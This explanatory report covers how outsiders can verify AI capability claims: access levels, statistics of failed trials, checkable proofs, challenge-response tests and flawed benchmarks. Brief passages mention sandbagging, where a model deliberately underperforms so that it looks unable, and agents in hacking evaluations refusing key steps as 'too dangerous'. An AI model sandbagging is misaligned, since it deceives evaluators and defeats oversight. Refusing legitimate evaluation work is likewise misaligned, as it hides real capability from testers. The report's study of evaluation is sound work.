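# Verifying AI capabilities from outside: access to model weights, training pipelines and evaluation logs

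## What is a capability claim, and what would it take to check one?

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can or cannot do. Developers make these claims when they release a model, compare it with a rival's, or argue that it is safe to sell because it lacks some dangerous skill. Customers, investors and governments act on these claims but usually cannot see the tests behind them. The developer picks the tests, runs them on its own computers and decides which results to publish.

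The models discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text by predicting what comes next. Their abilities emerge from training rather than from code written line by line, so even the developer has to test a model to find out what it can do.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, rather than a score on a named test or the outcome of a single question. One wrong answer may come from random error, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answer. This definition suits ordinary talk about what a model is good at, but it fits less well with developers' claims that concern a single event.

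### From a training run to a published score

The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 family of language models, so their development is unusually easy to follow from beginning to end. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the larger version, which has 32 billion weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run, alter and examine the model.

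Training adjusts those numbers as the model processes text. Olmo 3 trained first on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and computer code, then on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics and programming, and then on another 100 billion that taught it to handle long documents. Next it trained on worked examples with the reasoning written out, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The training pipeline consists of the data, code, training tasks, reward signals, settings and computing records.

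A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, and every test score belongs to a particular checkpoint. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, Olmo 3 scored 66.2% after training on the worked examples, 70.7% after training on the paired answers and 72.5% at its first release. The institute then continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips, and the resulting checkpoint, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 78.1%.

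To get that 78.1%, the testers put each question to the model 32 times, allowed it up to 32,768 tokens per response, fixed the amount of randomness in its output, removed the reasoning and used a program to compare the final answer with the correct one. Changing any of these choices could change the score, and Ettinger and colleagues note that some rival models would probably do better with a larger token allowance. Their paper also gives one rival, K2-V2, two different scores on the same instruction-following test, 85.3 in one table and 68.7 in another. A reader can't tell from the tables alone whether the settings, the grading software or something else changed between the two.

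An evaluation log, the full record of a test run, could settle that. Inspect is testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and its documentation page *Log Files* lists what a log contains: the task, model, settings, token use, any errors, and each test item's input, output, expected answer and score. If someone later corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log can also keep the old value, the editor's name and the reason.

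Testing a model on a mathematics question requires little besides the model, but many capability claims concern agents. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that use tools in a loop and decide for themselves how to approach a task. The software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts is called the scaffold. Building a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to AISI, research has found that such techniques can produce gains comparable to those from five to twenty times more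 training compute. A score therefore reflects both the model and the effort put into elicitation.

With Olmo 3, anyone with enough chips can repeat the whole training process. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, with checkpoints from every major stage of training. Such releases are exceptions. Some developers publish the final weights but not the training data, and the companies with the strongest models generally publish neither, so customers can only send text in and get text back.

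### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for what an outsider can see come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), which took some of them from software testing.

| Access | What the outsider has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Test questions; hand-made or automated searches for revealing prompts |
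| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal signals such as output probabilities | Searches that use those signals as a guide |
| White-box | Activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further | Study of the model's inner workings; stronger searches; fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, internal test results, staff | Review of the developer's methods; better-aimed tests |

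Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. Gradients measure how the result would change if each number that went into it changed slightly, and training uses them to determine which way to adjust the weights.

An auditor with white-box access might run any procedure on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. Outside-the-box access, which includes access to the developer's documents, is separate from access to the model, and an auditor may have either without the other. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, though whether a given check needs more depends a good deal on the claim.

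### Four kinds of claim

The simplest capability claim is an ability claim, which says that a model can do X, such as "Olmo 3.1 Think can solve the last problem of the 2025 AIME." One success establishes it, because the claim is only that some way of running the model produces the result. The answer must not have been in the prompt or the training data, and luck has to be an unlikely explanation. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries, whereas one correct answer to a multiple-choice question is almost no evidence of ability. Showing that the model usually solves a problem takes many attempts, because that is a claim about a rate.

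An inability claim, that the model cannot do X, is far more demanding. A developer might claim, for example, that its model cannot break into a company's network without help from a skilled human. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a paper on how developers could argue that a model is safe, says an "inability argument" must show that the model could not perform the dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else stood in its way. The argument has to cover every prompt, tool and scaffold, any number of attempts and any further training. An ability claim needs only one method of elicitation with an appreciable chance of success, while an inability claim needs that chance to be negligible for every method, and a tester can only try some of them.

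Hardly any claim that a model can't do a task would be true if taken literally, because someone with enough money could keep training the model until it learned the task. A usable claim has to specify who is trying and with what budget. AISI uses its elicitation experiments partly to relate what a model can do to the skill, expertise and computing power of different malicious actors.

Comparisons are a third kind of claim. Olmo 3.1 Think beats Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 7.2 points on the 2025 AIME (78.1 against 70.9), or about two of the exam's thirty questions. Chance variation between runs looks small by comparison, since Ettinger and colleagues found a standard deviation of about half a point on the 2024 exam. But repeated runs only show how much a model's score varies on the same thirty questions, and a different set might give a different gap. Olmo trails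 Qwen by 8.2 points on ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles.

A comparison between models also has to specify what is held equal. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends grading all outputs by the same criteria. It allows more flexibility in prompts and settings, because a poorly suited prompt gives little indication of what a model could do with a better one. Comparing two models under identical conditions supports a different claim from comparing each at its best, and can rank them differently.

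Process claims are the last kind. They describe how the model did X, for example without help, in one attempt or at a stated cost. Suppose a developer announces that its model proved a theorem on the first try with no human help. A mathematician can check the proof, but the proof doesn't show whether the model failed earlier or was given hints. If a model succeeds in only 2% of attempts, a developer who runs it a hundred times has an 87% chance of getting at least one success to publish.

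Cost claims can be wrong in the same way. The $2.75 million for Olmo 3 paid for the checkpoint that scored 72.5%. The checkpoint that scored 78.1% took the extra 21 days, which would add roughly $226,000 at the same price. Neither sum includes the earlier experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe. Ettinger and colleagues disclose all of this, but anyone who paired the 78.1% score with the $2.75 million cost would still be making a false process claim, even though both numbers are correct.

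### What 300 failures prove

Evidence for an inability claim usually consists of failed attempts. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 independent tries at a task and it never succeeds. If the true chance of success on each try is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this comes to 4.9%, for p = 0.5% to 22%, and for p = 0.1% to 74%. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the expression equal to 0.05:

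p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%.

The formula comes from ordinary statistics, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small medical studies in which no patient suffers a given side effect. A shortcut called the rule of three sets the limit at about 3/n after n trials without an event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

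A success rate below 1% may still allow a persistent user to succeed. The 300 failures are compatible with a true rate of 0.5%, and at that rate a user who can make 500 attempts and recognise a success has a 92% chance of getting one. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 straight failures.

The rule of three also assumes that attempts are independent. Dubois and colleagues describe a test in which an agent attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each. If it had failed all 400 attempts, the rule would suggest a ceiling of 0.75% on its success rate. But ten failures on a single challenge are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% on that challenge.

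The bigger limitation is that p describes the model in one set-up, with one prompt, one set of tools and one token allowance. A better scaffold has its own p, and the 300 failures don't set an upper bound on it. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly it looked for harm, as well as how many patients took part. For a capability test, the equivalent question is how thorough the elicitation was. The arithmetic also assumes that the model was doing its best, an assumption that *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* states explicitly. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, more trials of the same sort will not help.

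### Wrong results, and two different jobs

A capability test can miss an ability the model has or overestimate what the model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error a false negative and the second a false positive. The paper uses these terms for dangerous capabilities, but they also apply to harmless ones.

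Dubois and colleagues found what looks like a false negative in their work on hacking challenges. Scores were unexpectedly low, and when they read a sample of the logs they found agents that had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. Refusals were hiding part of the skill that the test was supposed to measure. False positives can occur if the test questions were in the training data (contamination) or if the grading software accepts wrong answers. Elicitation can also produce them, if the tester tunes prompts to the particular test items until the score overstates the general ability.

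A developer benefits from false positives when it advertises a model's skill, and from false negatives when it argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous. An outsider therefore has reason to look hardest for whichever error would support the developer's claim.

An outsider also has to decide whether to measure a model afresh or verify a developer's claim about it. Measuring afresh means running one's own tests to find out what the model can do. Verifying a claim means establishing that the stated result is true of the stated model under the stated conditions, so the outsider has to know which checkpoint the developer tested and how. Charnock and colleagues give two examples of such details, the sampling settings and whether the company ran its evaluation on a specially fine-tuned variant. They add that outsiders who want to repeat a test need continued access to the same model, even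 after updates have replaced it.

An evaluator can do one of the two jobs without doing the other. Faithfully re-running a flawed test reproduces the developer's number along with the flaw. An evaluator who gets 60% where the developer reported 70% has learned something about the model that customers can buy, but cannot yet say that the developer's figure was wrong, because the two runs may have used different checkpoints, scaffolds or token allowances.

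## Which claims can be checked from the model's outputs alone?

Doubts about checkpoints, scaffolds and token allowances matter much less when the evidence is an answer that anyone can check than when it is a score. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of quantum computing. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Mathematicians could check the proof without querying the model or examining its weights, which makes it a strong counterexample to the view that verification always requires inside access.

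### Why a proof needs no trust in its author

The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has degree d and variance v, it must have a variable that, when flipped, changes the value by at least a fixed power of v/d on average. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer queries to the data than an ordinary computer needs.

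PSI released the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in steps so small that a computer can check each one. Lean's kernel, the part that does the checking, confirms that every step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps. Checking a proof is easier than finding one because it means going through one argument instead of searching through an enormous number of possible ones. The check is the same whether the proof came from a secret model or a student.

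Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had seen an attempted proof fail in 2019. He had not yet understood the new AI proof himself, but *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) gives two reasons for believing it, both of which rest on the text of the proof alone. The proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts had gone over it and understood it.

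A certificate covers only the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that it matches the claim in English. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is an example. With the best possible method, multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations. The schoolbook method gives an exponent of 3. Decades of work had lowered that to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4.

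It was already known from October that a method that fast exists, and outsiders have since re-proved it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) lists an independent proof by Rafael Pass and a more general version by Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam. Shpilka (2026) wrote out the method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November result adds that no method can do better, which nobody could establish by running any number of algorithms.

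Maier read the short file that states the theorem for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a Lean proof establishes exactly a given statement from Lean's three standard axioms. The formal version leaves out division, which the main theorem in OpenAI's 111-page paper allows. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite fields (number systems such as the real numbers) can avoid division without raising the exponent. The certificate also leaves out other parts of the paper, such as its explicit bound for each matrix size.

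The remaining worry is a fault in the checking software. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an audit that Go Check Yourself, an online auditing project, carried out entirely from public files. The project rebuilt all 257,771 lines of the Lean proof without running any of OpenAI's build scripts, then put the result through two checkers written in different programming languages. Both accepted it, and the auditors found no added axioms and no unproved steps.

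Results without certificates deserve more caution. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of them formalised, after a sign error was found. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, nonetheless adopts the working assumption that any proof coming directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary. That is probably a good assumption, but it relies on the companies' record, and a certificate would let readers check a proof without relying on that record.

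### Challenge and response

The developer chooses which problem a published proof solves, so an outsider can get stronger evidence by setting the problem instead. It has to be hard to solve, with an answer that is easy to check. For example, the outsider might multiply two secret, newly chosen random primes, each several hundred digits long, and send the developer only the product. No publicly known method could recover the primes on today's computers, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. Because the primes are new and random, the developer can't have looked them up and no model can have memorised them.

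A model's correct response demonstrates an ability without revealing the method. In 1535, for example, Niccolò Tartaglia solved a rival's thirty problems involving cubic equations without disclosing his technique.

Modern cryptography is built from problems of this kind, so a claim to have weakened it suits such a test. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, in which the companies reported that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and exact timelines. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

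Governments have backed the claim to different degrees. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced on 2 December that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

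The US government therefore got its information from the companies, and Britain got it from the US. Independent cryptographers have no published method or broken key to examine. Aaronson, who has better contacts than most, wrote in late November that he was virtually certain the companies had at least one such discovery, but much less confident about what it was. The joint statement describes reporting to the government and consulting with it, and mentions no test in which an outsider chose the target.

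If one of the weaknesses affects digital signatures, such a test would be simple to set up. An agency would create a new pair of keys, give the company the public one and ask it to sign a sentence the agency chooses. Anyone with the public key could check the signature in a fraction of a second. The company could keep its method secret, but it would have to reveal which algorithm it claims to have broken so that the agency could make the right kind of key. It could limit that disclosure by running the test privately with a government, but everyone else would then have to trust that government's account of the result.

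The attack may also be too slow to demonstrate. Suppose the best public attack on a full-size key takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the secret one takes 2⁹⁶. The algorithm is weaker than its users thought, but nobody can carry out 2⁹⁶ steps. The agency could instead ask the company to break a smaller key. If the new attack cuts the exponent by a quarter at every key size, a key that takes 2⁸⁸ steps to break by the public method would take 2⁶⁶, which is about four million times less work and within reach of a large data centre. Success would show that the company has something new, but the agency would still need theory to determine whether the same saving holds for full-size keys.

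None of this would show that a model found the weakness. Whether one did matters a great deal to someone assessing the model, but not to a bank deciding when to replace its encryption.

### What a correct answer leaves open

In a 2026 lecture summarised in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that companies announcing solutions to open problems usually don't report how many problems the model failed on, what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians guided it, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

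OpenAI's release of 6 October is unusual because the number of failures is roughly known. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, including them makes the cost per result about eleven times higher. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so readers can't tell how much guidance the others had.

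Even a fully certified proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. OpenAI has a Lean-certified proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

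### Experiments that control the conditions

An outsider who runs the test can control much of this without seeing inside the model. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research group Epoch AI describes its test of five models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had one attempt per problem, a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access. They received credit only for a proof or disproof that passed a Lean check. None of the problems had a known solution as of August 2026, so the models could not have learned the answers from earlier publications. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

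Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and the number of problems it had solved rose to five. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Someone who saw only the five proofs and the bills for the successful runs would badly underestimate the cost of getting a proof.

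First Proof, a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, avoids contamination by using problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. Its first batch was run under loose conditions. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement, and that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

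By the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers were running the systems themselves. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes how they chose ten problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages and gave them to publicly available models through the developers' interfaces. Each system got one try per problem. Expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the organisers published the logs and the code.

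First Proof (2026) reports that each system had 24 hours and no human input. ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold that calls several companies' models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. In the previous batch, the same team's scaffold and OpenAI's model had each solved two fewer. A system built on Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 to run, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. Kimi K3's weights are public, so outsiders could have examined it more closely than the other models, but this test needed no more access to it than to the others.

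Ten problems is a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from problems of this kind, nine correct answers would be compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. A score of nine against seven is therefore weak evidence that one system is better, but the difference between either score and zero is hard to explain by luck.

### Which kinds of claim this settles

Outputs alone can settle a claim about a model's ability when the answer is easy to check and the test conditions rule out human help. Lean proofs and broken cryptographic keys are easy to check, but proofs in ordinary prose take more work. First Proof brought in thirty reviewers for two days to grade the answers to ten problems. An outsider can also check claims that compare two systems by running both on enough of the same problems.

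Whether a claim about process can be verified depends on who controlled the run. First Proof ran the test, so it can vouch for the 24-hour limit and that its own staff gave no hints, but it relied on the developers to serve the models they said they were serving. PSI says its system needed only three days, but the proof would look the same if the system had taken three months.

Outputs alone cannot verify that a model is unable to do something. Challenge and response works because the developer wants to succeed, and a company that wants its model to look harmless can return a wrong answer. An honest failure is also weak evidence, because the model might succeed with a larger budget. Three of the Erdős problems that Astra solved cost more than $300 in every successful attempt, so a tester who stopped at the benchmark's budget would have counted them as beyond the model. The same limit applies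 to safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement that they are strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. No answer the companies send back could prove that these safeguards work, even though a forged signature could prove that the cryptographic weaknesses are real.

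## Why do public benchmark scores fall short as proof?

Most capability claims rest on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, and a score reduces hundreds of answers to one number. A developer can report that number truthfully and still leave readers with a wrong idea of what the model can do.

### Memorised answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability from August 2024 until early 2026. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix. To pass, the fixed code must pass hidden tests that the original code fails, as well as hidden tests that check whether the fix broke anything else. OpenAI built the benchmark by asking experts to review 1,699 tasks from an older one and keeping those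 that looked sound.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one reason. The software projects behind the tasks and their fixes are public, and many AI developers train on public code. To find out what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. In one case, Gemini recited the fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

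The other reason was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. One task is to write a program that reads Python type hints, but its tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another task, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three.

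The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model not trained on the answers would have trouble scoring much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Contamination also makes the faulty tests easier to pass, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the detail that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly named the software release that had introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them the model solved from memory, and a lucky guess would also have passed.

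OpenAI found this contamination by prompting the three models, two of which belonged to rivals, so it didn't need inside access. But a clean result from such a test would be weak evidence that a model hadn't trained on the tasks, since it may have learned from text it can't reproduce. Someone with access to the training data could search it for the tasks directly.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It may have memorized the solutions, but OpenAI also found tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass.

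The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because models were copying the correct fix from the project's record of past changes. When another test replaced it, the overall score of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests.

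Faulty tests don't always change how AI systems rank, though. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The old scores were usually good enough for choosing the better of two agents, but they were too low as estimates of how much an agent could do.

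### Publishing the best of many variants

Even a perfect set of questions gives a noisy score. Suppose a model has a true score of 50% and answers 500 questions. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

If the developer tests ten equally good variants of the model and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high. When the errors are independent, the highest of ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which is about 3.4 points here. The developer would then report a score of 53.4% that the model did achieve, although its true value is 50%.

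The selection bias is smaller if the variants all answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. An easy set of questions then raises every variant's score equally, and the developer can select only for chance differences between the scores.

The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies were privately testing many unreleased variants there and could publish the score of whichever one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

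Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To estimate how much private testing helps, they entered the same checkpoint of a Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

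LMArena, which ran the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies lies within the margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. That is true, but a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. At that level of precision, the best of 27 equally good variants would be expected to score roughly 20 points too high. More votes shrink this bias. LMArena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in.

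LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If one variant is better than the others, releasing it and publishing its score doesn't mislead anyone. New votes can separate a real advantage from a lucky score, because only the real advantage will persist. The site, now called Arena, has adopted this remedy. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its rules as of April 2026 still let developers test several variants in private, but a score from before release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

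Collecting new votes can't correct for a model trained to please the Arena's users. Companies that test models on the Arena also receive its users' prompts, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, adding Arena conversations to a model's training data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the Arena, but did little for its performance on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts graded by a language model, with no human voters. The experiment shows that training on a site's prompts can raise scores on similar prompts without much general improvement, but not how large the effect is on the Arena itself.

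### When a developer owns the questions

Keeping questions unpublished is the obvious defence against contamination. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Erdős test, commissioned several hundred problems from mathematicians for FrontierMath and kept nearly all of them secret. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of them. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

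The FrontierMath problems were less secret than readers supposed. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had paid for 300 of them, owned them and had access to their solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about. Epoch AI announced the partnership around the time of the o3 result but didn't explain OpenAI's ownership and access until later.

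Access to the answers doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them, but a developer can also use answers in subtler ways, such as to choose the checkpoint or prompt for the official run. Readers of the announcement couldn't rule this out.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that the released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Several innocent explanations could account for the drop. BusinessGhana quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems (180, against 290 in the rerun). OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version of o3, said that the public one was a different model. Outsiders can't tell from public information how much each of these contributed.

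Epoch AI's remedy was a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If access to solutions helps, an OpenAI model should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those problems and 42% of the held-out ones on the main part of the benchmark. On Tier 4, the hardest part, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar Tier 4 pattern for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% and 50% respectively.

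The Tier 4 results are the opposite of what leaked answers would produce, unless the held-out problems are much easier. The results on the main part are less reassuring. Only 53 of its 290 problems have held-out solutions, so the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the real advantage could be anywhere from zero to 25 points. A held-out set this small could expose wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a modest benefit. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems and could in principle work out the solutions itself.

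### Different conditions, different scores

Two companies can run the same questions on the same model and get different results. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface used to connect to the model also matters. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on one agent test between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use.

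Even the amount of memory on the test computer can affect the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources. The score was 6 points higher under the loosest limit than under the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks by methods that tighter limits had made impossible, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any lead below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

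The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83.

A developer could describe this model as solving the problem 20% of the time or 83% of the time, depending on whether it counts single attempts or sets of eight. The second figure is useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer, such as a mathematician with a Lean checker, but much less useful to a customer who would have to pick the right answer out of eight plausible ones.

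Scores on real benchmarks rise less with repeated attempts because some problems are harder than others. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the main FrontierMath problems 32 times for *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). The last column of the table shows the expected result if the model had the same 29% chance of solving each problem.

| Attempts per problem | Problems GPT-5 solved at least once | If every problem had a 29% chance |
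|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 32 | 46% | Nearly 100% |

GPT-5 evidently solved some problems almost every time and others never. Epoch AI gave it another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Extra attempts still raised the score by 17 points, far more than the gap between most rival models. They can also make a weaker system look equal to a stronger one. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the problems in one run, and the ordinary GPT-5.4 also reached 38% when Epoch AI counted every problem it solved in any of ten runs.

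The token allowance had a smaller effect in these experiments. GPT-5 scored 25% with the usual allowance and 29% with ten times as much. Part of that gain was probably chance, because GPT-5 had exceeded the usual limit on only 3% of the problems.

### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when strong models solve nearly all of its solvable questions. Further improvement then barely raises the score. Halving the failure rate from 50% to 25% adds 25 points, but halving it from 4% to 2% adds only 2. On a 500-question test, that 2-point gain is slightly too small to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

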